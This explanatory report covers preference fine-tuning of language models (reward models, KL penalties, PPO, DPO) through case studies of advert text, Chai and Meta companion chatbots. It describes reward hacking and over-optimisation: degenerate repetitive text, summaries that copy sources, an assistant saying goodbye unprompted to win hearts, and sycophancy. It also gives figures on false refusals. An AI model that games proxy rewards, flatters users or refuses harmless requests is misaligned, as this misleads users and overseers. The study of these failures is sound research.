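# Tuning AI Models to Narrow Human Preferences, and What It Shows About General Alignment

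## What is a narrow preference, and how does it become a training target?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and then train it further to write what somebody wants to read. For this second stage they often use records of human preference, such as which of two answers a paid rater picked, which reply earned a thumbs up, or which advert drew a click. Some of these records concern very small matters. People disagree about whether training on small matters teaches us anything about making AI systems behave well in general, partly because they mean different things by the question.

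One example of a narrow preference is which wording of an advert people click on more often. Suppose a bookshop runs two versions of an advert on Facebook, with the same picture, title and target audience but different wording. Facebook shows each version 10,000 times, and 300 people click on version A and 340 on version B. The click-through rate, which is clicks divided by showings, is 3.0% for A and 3.4% for B. Meta, which owns Facebook, has a huge number of such pairs because advertisers have long tested several wordings of the same advert. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned about 7 million of these pairs into training data for a model that rewrites advertisers' text. In each pair, the wording with the higher click-through rate counted as the preferred one.

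The bookshop has found a narrow preference, which is what some group of people favours in one limited respect. Here the group is whoever happened to see the advert, and what they favour is the wording that gets them to click. The figures don't show whether these people liked the shop, bought a book, or felt cheated when the page opened.

The bookshop wants sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and explain that they used clicks instead because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. A click is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants.

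General alignment is much broader than a narrow preference, and the word "alignment" has no settled meaning. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) collected rival uses of it: aligning a system with our standards, motives, intentions or goals, or with the preferences people reveal, state or would hold under ideal conditions. They compare the word to a political slogan that everyone can support because each group gives it a different meaning. In this report, a system has general alignment if it reliably tries to do what its users and overseers want, without serious harm to others, across situations outside its training. An advert-writing model that wins clicks on next month's adverts has met almost none of this definition, because it has only worked in situations very like those it was trained on.

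### Practice, evidence and cause

A success with adverts might bear on general alignment in three separate ways, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

The most down-to-earth connection between narrow tuning and general alignment is that they can use the same tools. Engineers who have learned to gather comparisons, fit a score to them and stop the model from drifting can do the same when the target is honesty or caution. Jiang and colleagues present their method as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique OpenAI cited when it announced ChatGPT, and the formulas match almost line by line. This connection is hard to deny, though a tool that works on a narrow target may still fail on a broad one.

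Others treat narrow success as evidence about how hard the general problem is. If a company can get a model to write what people like to click, perhaps similar methods could get a model to do what people want. That inference depends largely on whether a task like writing adverts contains the hard part of the general problem. Theorists distinguish narrow value learning, in which a system learns what people want within one task, from ambitious value learning, in which it would learn a full account of what they value. Someone could be good at building the first kind of system without knowing how to build the second.

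The question of cause is whether training a model for one purpose also changes how it behaves when used for others. It may, because the same network that writes adverts can also answer medical questions. A model trained to write adverts that get more clicks might become pushier with users who never see an advert, or it might be unharmed or even improve. Only tests on tasks other than the trained one can settle this. The answer can differ from the answers on practice and evidence, since a company might learn excellent methods from a model that its own tuning had damaged.

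### From choices to a score

Training usually begins with a model that has already learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Developers then collect comparisons by showing people two or more outputs for the same prompt and having them pick the one they prefer. In Meta's case, different people see different wordings, and clicks determine which wording wins. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

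Comparisons exist only for texts that people have seen, while training needs a verdict on texts that nobody has seen yet. Developers fill the gap with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Its output for any text is a single number, the reward. To get from choices to numbers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each text a has a hidden score r(a), and that people's choices reflect these scores with some noise:

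P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two texts have equal scores, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change these probabilities.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the training procedure computes a loss, a number to push down:

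loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen text 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 2.13 when it scores the rejected text 2 points higher, so the worst mistakes have the most effect on the parameters during training. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the comparisons only once, to keep the reward model from memorising them.

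The formula assumes that each text has one hidden score, which limits the preferences it can represent. If a group of people favours A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can fit them, and the procedure will settle on a compromise without any warning. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair for the wording of adverts.

### From a score to a changed model

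The next stage is preference fine-tuning, which trains a model further so that its outputs score higher against recorded human preferences or a model of those preferences. Maximizing average reward alone works badly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model this way to continue stories cheerfully. It produced meaningless strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which scored well on an automatic measure of positive sentiment.

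Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference fine-tuning. The full objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, reference model)

To compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, we divide the probability that the tuned model writes a text by the probability that the reference model writes it, take the natural logarithm, and average over everything the tuned model writes. The result, measured in nats, is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats in their cheerful model. At that divergence, a typical continuation from the tuned model is about 22,000 times likelier than under the original. The constant β (beta) sets the penalty for each nat, so a large β keeps the tuned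 model close to the reference model.

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best model multiplies the old probability of every possible output by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. To prove this, we can write the objective as a single average of reward − β × log(new probability / old probability). Dividing by −β turns maximising this average into minimising the KL divergence between the new model and the reweighted distribution, minus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is the reweighted distribution.

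Suppose that only three replies to some prompt are possible:

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Applying them gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing these by their sum, 2.79, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, with a divergence of 0.32 nats. Halving β squares each multiplier, which raises the average reward to 1.76 and the divergence to 0.92 nats. The second increase in reward is smaller than the first and adds more divergence.

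If we add a fourth reply, D, which the reference model would write once in a thousand times and the reward model wrongly scores at 5, it gets about 5% of the probability at β = 1 and 62% at β = 0.5. An error on a rare text that hardly matters under a strong penalty can therefore dominate under a weak one. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

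Developers can't list and reweight every possible reply, so they approximate the solution. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both Meta and Ziegler's team used, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the procedure raises the probability of replies that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Another network predicts the expected score, and a cap limits how far the model can move in any one round. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) omits this network. The model instead writes several replies to the same prompt, and each is judged against the group's average score. Rejection sampling is a cruder method in which the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 replies to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and developers run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the replies it picked. This method has no explicit penalty for drifting, but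 a model that imitates only its own output can change only so much in any one round.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the solution to find the reward. If the new probability of a reply is the old one times exp(reward/β), rescaled, then the reward must equal β times the logarithm of new over old, plus a term that is the same for every reply to that prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a loss that developers can compute from the comparisons and the two language models alone, without training a separate reward model or generating new replies during training. Lambert reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than the reinforcement learning methods. He also holds that the choice among DPO and its many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. Studies of what narrow tuning does to a model should therefore pay more attention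 to the contents of the comparisons than to the choice of algorithm.

### The first language-model case

Lambert's history of the field traces this work on language models to a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. Two years earlier, researchers had trained agents to play Atari games using human choices between short clips of play. Ziegler's team, at OpenAI, applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They already used the main parts of the method: a learned reward, a KL penalty, and PPO.

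"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" covers four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a short book excerpt for about a sentence. Labellers hired through Scale AI chose from four continuations, picking the most "positive and happy" in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. The remaining two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles.

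Tuning a model's style took relatively few human comparisons. With 5,000, labellers preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description, and 20,000 comparisons did no better. Ziegler and colleagues also tuned a model using a classifier that had learned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases, so a few thousand direct judgements specified "happy" better than a proxy built for a related task. They note that the people who judged the results came from the same pool as those who supplied the training data, so a high score shows that the model fitted those people's preferences, not that they had judged well.

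The problem became visible with summaries, where after 60,000 comparisons the model had become what the team called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases, but they liked it less than a program that simply copied the first three sentences.

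Labellers favoured copied summaries partly because their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation. Accuracy cannot fully explain the preference, because the human-written summaries were accurate too and, in the researchers' own view, captured the message better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes the rest to labellers wanting to work fast, which they could do by following a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it." Training therefore optimised for what these labellers rewarded under these working conditions, which was not what the researchers meant by good summaries.

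The labels were unreliable from the start. When two labellers each picked the best of four options, they chose the same happy continuation 38% of the time and the same Reddit summary 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Two of the researchers agreed with each other in about 60% of cases, which is better but still not a solid standard.

In a well-known accident from the project, a bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would have produced gibberish, because the penalty for leaving natural language would have flipped too and become a bonus. But the bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, which cancelled the first reversal and left the penalty intact. Training therefore pushed the model towards fluent English that people would rate as low as possible. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative,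 however cheerful it was, so the model soon wrote only that, even when it started from an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The incident shows that the reward model had learned a strong prohibition on explicit text from a task about happy sentences.

OpenAI's next attempt focused on the labellers. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company acknowledged that its earlier labellers had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought average, and said it had hired about 80 people to improve the quality of the data. The paper on that project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports that labellers and researchers now agreed almost as often as researchers agreed with each other, and that the models were not merely optimising length or copying. It also contains an early sign that a tuned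 preference can transfer beyond its training data. A model tuned only on Reddit posts wrote summaries of news articles that were nearly as good as the dataset's reference summaries. This transfer was only from one kind of summary to another, which is far from general alignment.

### What a specifier has to decide

Whoever sets up such training makes at least five choices, some without noticing: whose preference to follow, what the preference is about, how to measure it, what period to cover, and which limits to apply. The choices in the two cases so far were as follows.

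| Choice | Advert text (Jiang and colleagues) | Happy continuations (Ziegler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preference | Facebook users who saw the advert | Paid labellers, guided by the researchers' instructions and examples |
| About what | The body text, all else being equal | Which of four continuations is happiest |
| Measured how | Click-through rate, with at least 2,000 showings per wording | One pick out of four |
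| Over what period | Up to the click | The moment of reading |
| Against which limits | KL penalty; penalty for length | KL penalty; no explicit or offensive text; fixed low reward for text without a timely full stop |

More than one group's preferences are usually involved. Advertisers have to select an ad's wording before Facebook shows it to anyone, but Meta's reward model did not account for their choices, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation. People within a group can also disagree. Suppose that 70% of people prefer reply A and 30% prefer reply B, and that the reference model writes each half the time. At β = 1, the ideal tuned model writes A 70% of the time. At β = 0.5 it writes A 84% of the time, and at β = 0.1, 99.98%. Picking a low β can therefore nearly eliminate the reply the minority prefers, without anyone having decided to do so.

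Kirk and colleagues distinguish preference targets in two ways. A target may be broad ("the better answer") or specific ("the more honest answer"), and its definition may be prescriptive, with detailed guidelines that every rater must follow, or descriptive, with each rater free to interpret it. Disagreement between raters counts as error under a prescriptive definition but as information under a descriptive one. They point out that Ziegler and colleagues waver between the two approaches, calling the judging of summaries subjective and, on the same page, discussing disagreement as "noise" to average away. Broad targets can capture qualities that no one thought to list, but they lose the reasons behind a choice, and raters can fall back on shortcuts such as length.

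Both teams tried absolute numbers before switching to comparisons. Ziegler's labellers at first rated texts from 1 to 10, but two good labellers would use the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed. Meta tried predicting click-through rates directly and found that the resulting reward model was worse at ranking similar wordings, the only thing the company needed it to do. Comparisons solve that problem, but the thing being compared can still be the wrong one. For example, Kirk and colleagues mention a dataset whose makers describe Reddit upvotes as a measure of "helpfulness", although people upvote for many reasons.

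When people specify a training target, the choice they most easily overlook is the period it covers, because the standard method makes that choice for them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation and later rewards count. In the usual set-up for language models, as Lambert describes it, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and it ends when the reply is scored. The score reflects later outcomes, such as whether the reader comes back, regrets the purchase or finds out that the answer was false, only if somebody builds them into the measure.

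When a reward measures only a narrow preference, limits on how far the model can move from the reference model have to preserve everything else that people want. In the style tasks, the labellers judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty helped define the task as well as limit how far the model moved. Jiang and colleagues list several things their reward left out, including creativity, an advertiser's wish for a particular tone, and the variety of adverts that users see. Such qualities stay roughly as they were in the reference model unless they happen to rise or fall with the score. Length rose with the score, and the advert model tended to write text that was too long, which no advertiser had requested, so the team subtracted a penalty for every token.

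## How have companies tuned chatbots for engagement?

Unlike a click on an advert, a conversation with a chatbot can go on for months. Companies that run chatbots for entertainment therefore track engagement, meaning how much people chat and whether they come back. Engagement is also a narrow preference, because it measures whether people kept talking, not whether they were later glad they did. Two companies have described in detail how they tuned for it: Chai Research in 2023, with a small model and a simple method, and Meta in 2026, with 15 successive versions of a much larger model.

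### Labels from what users do

People use the Chai app to talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. To make it more engaging, they derived labels automatically from users' behaviour instead of paying raters to compare replies.

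They tried three kinds of label. The first marks a reply as bad if it was among the last one or two before the user left, and good otherwise. The second marks a reply as bad if the user pressed the app's "retry" button to replace it. The third uses star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. Chai Research wrote on its blog that the more than 70 million replies it served each day produced about 14 million retries, 6 million conversation endings and 700,000 ratings.

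These labels are also crude. If someone stops chatting because their bus has arrived, the last reply still gets a bad label. Accidents like this should average out over millions of examples, but systematic errors won't. For example, a polite goodbye nearly always comes just before the end of a conversation, so the first kind of label marks it as a failure.

The team trained a reward model on these labels to predict whether a reply would get a good label. The reward model was based on GPT-2, with as few as 124 million parameters. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, does not change the chatbot's parameters. It also limits the damage from a mistaken score. A reply that the chatbot would draft once in a thousand tries can reach users at most about four times in a thousand, however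 highly the reward model scores it.

### Longer chats and returning users

Chai's main goal was retention, the share of new users who send at least one message on the thirtieth day after joining. Measuring it takes a month, during which a bad chatbot could annoy users. The team therefore used a faster substitute, mean conversation length, which is the average number of messages a user sends in a session. They measured both with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions and compare their behavior.

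Even conversation length was hard to measure. Half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few enormous conversations therefore dominated the average and kept it from stabilizing. Irvine and colleagues averaged only over conversations of up to 100 messages, which made the figure stable but excluded the heaviest use. It also meant that a change that lengthened a chat from 90 messages to 110 would remove that chat from the average.

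The method's improvement on this measure grew by about 11 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training examples, reaching about 50% with 24 million. Choosing among 16 drafts instead of four added about 14 more points, and the largest gain in any test was about 70%. But the team stayed with four drafts. Generating more takes more computing and can slow the chatbot down, and an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

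The retention test compared three groups of new users, each given a different reward model, with a group that had no reward model. Each of the three groups had at least 10,000 users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

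Of the three labels, the one that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The gap in retention between the first two rows is about twice their combined uncertainty, so it is probably real. The 70% gain in length and the gain of over 30% in retention come from different tests, although Irvine and colleagues write in their abstract that the first "translates to" the second. The reward model that produced the retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

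One likely reason is that a retry identifies a reply the user disliked, and avoiding bad replies may matter more than finding brilliant ones. The star ratings are consistent with this. A reward model trained to predict four stars, the maximum, had almost no effect on conversation length, while one trained to predict three or more lengthened conversations by 9.8%. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, by MiniMax, the company behind the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, makes a similar point about role-play. People disagree about what makes a reply good, but they easily spot a wrong one, such as a prickly character suddenly confessing affection. MiniMax now tests models mainly by looking for such errors in simulated conversations. It had found A/B tests slow, and sometimes misleading with long-standing users, who rejected even better models because a familiar character no longer sounded the same.

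### Meta's two measures

Meta lets users create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the model behind these characters. Every version started from the 70-billion-parameter size of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by the spring of 2025.

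Meta judged the released versions by two measures, each taken over a seven-day A/B test. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which the average user was active. If Y(i,d) is 1 when user i engaged on day d and 0 otherwise, then for n users and D days

breadth = (1/n) × Σᵢ [(1/D) × Σ_d Y(i,d)]

Engagement depth is the amount of use among people who used the product at all. If S(i) is user i's total activity over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and A(i) is 1 when S(i) is above zero and 0 otherwise, then

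depth = Σᵢ S(i) / Σᵢ A(i)

Meta reports each result as a lift, the percentage by which the group with the new model exceeded the group with the old one.

Suppose a group has three users. One chats every day for a week and sends 70 messages, one chats on a single day and sends 5, and one never chats. Breadth is (1 + 1/7 + 0)/3, or 0.38, and depth is 75/2, or 37.5 messages. If a new model drove away the second user, breadth would fall to 0.33 but depth would rise to 70. Depth can rise just because casual users have left, so a gain in depth means little unless breadth has at least held steady.

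Nobody can train a model directly on these measures because, according to Nie and colleagues, they are non-differentiable. No formula links the model's parameters to what a crowd of people does over a week, so nobody can calculate which small change to the parameters would help. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a formula, since PPO and GRPO require only a score for each reply. But a week's test yields one breadth figure and one depth figure for a huge number of replies, so developers can't tell from them which replies made the difference.

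### What Meta trained on instead

Meta based its main reward on the judgments of trained annotators, who read a character's description and a conversation, then ranked two possible replies by how engaging they were. Some annotators judged finished conversations, while others chatted with the characters and judged replies as they went. The team fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to these choices. They trained a second model that takes both replies as input together, and used it only to check results. They also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as whether a user would continue within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or react with a heart.

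Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators' comparisons, whose quality they could control, because data on users' behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. This added another proxy, because breadth and depth measure what users do, while the reward model learned what annotators find engaging. Only the A/B tests could show whether the two matched.

Each version went through the same cycle. The team sampled recent conversations, had annotators judge replies, and retrained the reward models. They then used rejection sampling to pick replies to users' messages for supervised fine-tuning, and mixed in safety examples and Llama's own training data. Next, they ran a small round of DPO to fix urgent problems with safety and style. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding each reply separately.

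In this cycle, training the same model on messages from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones made depth 10.6% higher. The reward models also became less accurate over time. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons from finished conversations, but only 55.8% of November's. On November's live chats it scored 50%, the level of chance. A reward model that needs constant retraining has learned preferences that are quite specific to a short period, even within one product.

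### Eight releases and one failure

The table below gives the lifts for the eight released versions. The last two columns give the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's. Meta calculated it separately for prompts from real users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, testers' prompts |
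|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of eight releases raised both breadth and depth, with best lifts of 8.8% and 19.4%. By their own figures, each measure rose in seven releases, but only six releases raised both. In four of those six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were statistically significant. Not all of the gains came from better conversation. Version 9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, as much as the whole lift for that release.

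The best results in a series of tests also tend to overstate the true effect, since chance helps decide which result is best. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, corrected for this when they tuned Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Over eight rounds, they rewrote its prompt (the standing instructions it receives) without changing the model's parameters, each time keeping the version that brought the most users back the next day. Multiplying the measured gains gave an improvement of 29.4%, which fell to 13.2% after the correction. Nie and colleagues report Meta's largest lifts without such a correction, though these would probably shrink less because they are large compared with their margins of error.

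Version 12 was the clear failure. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of users' prompts, the highest rate of any release, yet breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation. They argue that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards kinds of reply that the reward model could not score reliably, so high scores for those replies meant little. The win rate on testers' prompts had dropped to 43.7%, which was a warning that the improvement was specific to the conversations used in training.

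Afterwards they decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit and did well. In their results table, however, version 14 reached 68.1% on users' prompts and had the largest breadth gain. Version 11 had also been above 65%, with an 18.2% gain in depth. The gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts separates the failure from the successes much better. It was 27 points for version 12, which failed, and no more than 11 for any other release. With only one failure to learn from, either rule is a guess, but a rule based on the gap has a clearer rationale, because a model that had improved in general should do better on both sets of prompts.

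### Why users' reactions made a poor reward

Nie and colleagues found their predictors of user behaviour unsuitable for rewarding the model directly for the hearts and thumbs-up that users give. They attribute this to four biases.

Users often don't react to a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to answer at length when it should ask. They also tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. Rewarding these replies encourages flattery, which Nie and colleagues link to the sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests) that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model that predicts reactions can score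 well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply. Much of its score may also reflect how happy the user already was in earlier turns.

Another team at Meta had seen the effect of the bias towards goodbyes when hearts are used as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI assistant would get a heart. Only about one reply in a thousand did. Across ten versions of the assistant that were not trained to win hearts, the model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

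The team then used it as a reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% when the hearts reward had a weight of 0.1, and by 28% at 0.3. But under the stronger setting, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%, against 4% under the weaker setting. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the assistant had learned a real but useless pattern in users' behaviour. Chai's continuation label has the opposite fault because it penalises every goodbye, including welcome ones.

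Predictions of user behaviour can also fail even when no model has been trained to score well on them. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested whether Meta could forecast the result of an A/B test on engagement before running it. They used a classifier trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. Across 113 comparisons from eight experiments, 72 of its predictions were confident, and 31 of those got the direction wrong, all when comparing models of different capability tiers. A formula that combined the classifier with other information, including which model belonged to the higher tier, made no such errors. Between models of the same tier, the classifier gave no confident prediction for 10 of the 33 comparisons where users' behaviour clearly differed, and it was not clear that the formula did better. Signals from users seem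 more trustworthy for comparing similar models than very different ones.

Because of these problems, Meta's CharacterFlywheel team ultimately kept only two predictors, one for whether a user would continue the conversation and one for whether they would give a thumbs-up. The team used them to help rank replies for supervised fine-tuning, where they could do less harm than in reinforcement learning.

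### Habits and disagreements in the data

An experiment with emojis suggests that a chatbot's bad habits need not come from the reward. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis themselves could not raise a reply's score. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute the increase to the conversation history, because language models imitate the style of earlier turns and many of the training conversations already contained emojis. This is plausible, though the reward model may also have favoured cheerful wording, which tends to bring emojis with it. The team then began cleaning up the training conversations as well as the text sent to the reward model.

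Another difficulty with the annotators' judgements was that "engaging" has no agreed meaning. To see how much this mattered, the team had three people judge each pair of replies. They then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three people agreed, every judgement including contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen judgement per pair. The results for the reward model that scores one reply at a time were as follows.

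| Training data | Accuracy on single judgements | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Messy labels made little difference in training. Every version of the data produced nearly the same accuracy on unanimous pairs, where all the raters agreed. But messy labels made progress hard to measure, because the trained models looked hardly better than the untrained one when tested against a single person's opinion. A company can therefore train on cheap, messy labels but needs to test on labels that people agree on. Unanimous pairs leave out the cases where tastes differ, so a score on them measures only how well the model has learned the preferences most people share.

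### What happened to other abilities

Nie and colleagues also tested the model on standard benchmarks unrelated to social chat. They compared the launch version, version 7, with the ordinary Llama model of the same size. The results for version 14 come from their appendix.

| Benchmark | Llama baseline | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
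| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |

The launch version scored worse on every row, slightly in general knowledge and much more in harder mathematics and programming. By version 14, after seven more rounds of tuning for engagement, general knowledge had fully recovered and mathematics had partly recovered, while programming had fallen further. These later results complicate the idea that tuning for engagement weakens other abilities. If it did so steadily, the scores in the first four rows should have kept falling.

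The training data mix is at least as likely a cause. Meta included some of Llama's own training examples to protect these abilities and adjusted the proportions over time. It reports no model trained the same way but without the engagement reward, so we can't isolate the effect of that reward. The benchmarks show that a company can tune a model for social chat and keep most of its general ability, though programming is an exception.

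The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Annotators had also marked and rewritten such replies, so the improvement was not just a side effect of tuning for engagement.

### Safety and wellbeing

On safety, Nie and colleagues mostly describe procedures. Automatic classifiers check characters, users' messages and the model's replies, people review doubtful cases, and a new version must pass automated tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) before release. The paper doesn't report how often the released models broke the safety rules, but it does give figures for excessive caution, such as preachy replies and refusals of harmless requests. The results table shows false refusals on users' prompts falling from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15, although the text describes a fall from over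 20% to under 5%. Neither set of figures shows whether the model also answered more requests it should have refused.

They describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", yet none of their measures covers wellbeing. They didn't ask users whether they felt better or lonelier, slept less, or later regretted the time they spent. A seven-day test also couldn't have detected a dependence that takes months to form. Depth counts a lonely person's hundredth message of the night the same as anyone else's first. Li and colleagues are blunter about their own work at Meta: "The optimization target is not user welfare." They point out that people may return within six hours because the assistant helped them, or because it didn't and they still need an answer.

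The best case for treating engagement as a sign of benefit comes from Ash. Zhu and colleagues tuned it to bring users back the next day rather than to improve scores on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about symptoms of depression, because questionnaires are a burden and many people stop filling them in. They cite a study of Ash's users in which those who engaged more also improved more on the PHQ-9, and they argue that a chatbot can't help people who never come back. But this is only an association, and people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using an app. Even if engagement does help, the link may not hold once the company selects for return visits. As a precaution against this, Zhu and colleagues ran separate tests for safety and sycophancy before comparing return rates, and discarded any new prompt that did worse than the current one.

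## How have companies tuned text to sell?

Adverts are easier to tune than conversations because thousands of people see the same few sentences, and each of them clicks or doesn't, usually within seconds. Since about 2019, researchers have used reinforcement learning to write adverts that win more clicks, but for years few of them measured how much the click reward itself contributed. Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023), in *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, found only one study that had done so. Meta has since tested AdLlama, its model for rewriting advertisers' text, with nearly 35,000 advertisers.

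### From old adverts to a reward

When an advertiser types in text, Meta's Text Generation tool suggests other wordings. The advertiser can select up to five versions, edit them, or ignore them. The tool launched in November 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to imitate a larger model's rewrites, which followed instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". A second model also learned from contractors' rewrites. Jiang and colleagues made AdLlama by training this second model further, with clicks as the reward. They call using a measured result as the reward "reinforcement learning with performance feedback".

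As in the bookshop example, both adverts in each of Meta's 7 million training pairs had the same picture, title and targeting. This matters because adverts for flats and adverts for restaurants draw clicks at very different rates, however good the writing. As a rough model, we can split the log-odds of a click into two parts:

log-odds of a click = context + wording

Comparing the two adverts in a pair removes the context and leaves only the difference in wording. A model that predicts click-through rates directly has to learn the context as well, which is probably why the one Meta tried was worse at ranking similar wordings. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) also trained on pairs when they tuned Meta's marketing emails, because click rates shift with audience, season and placement as well as wording.

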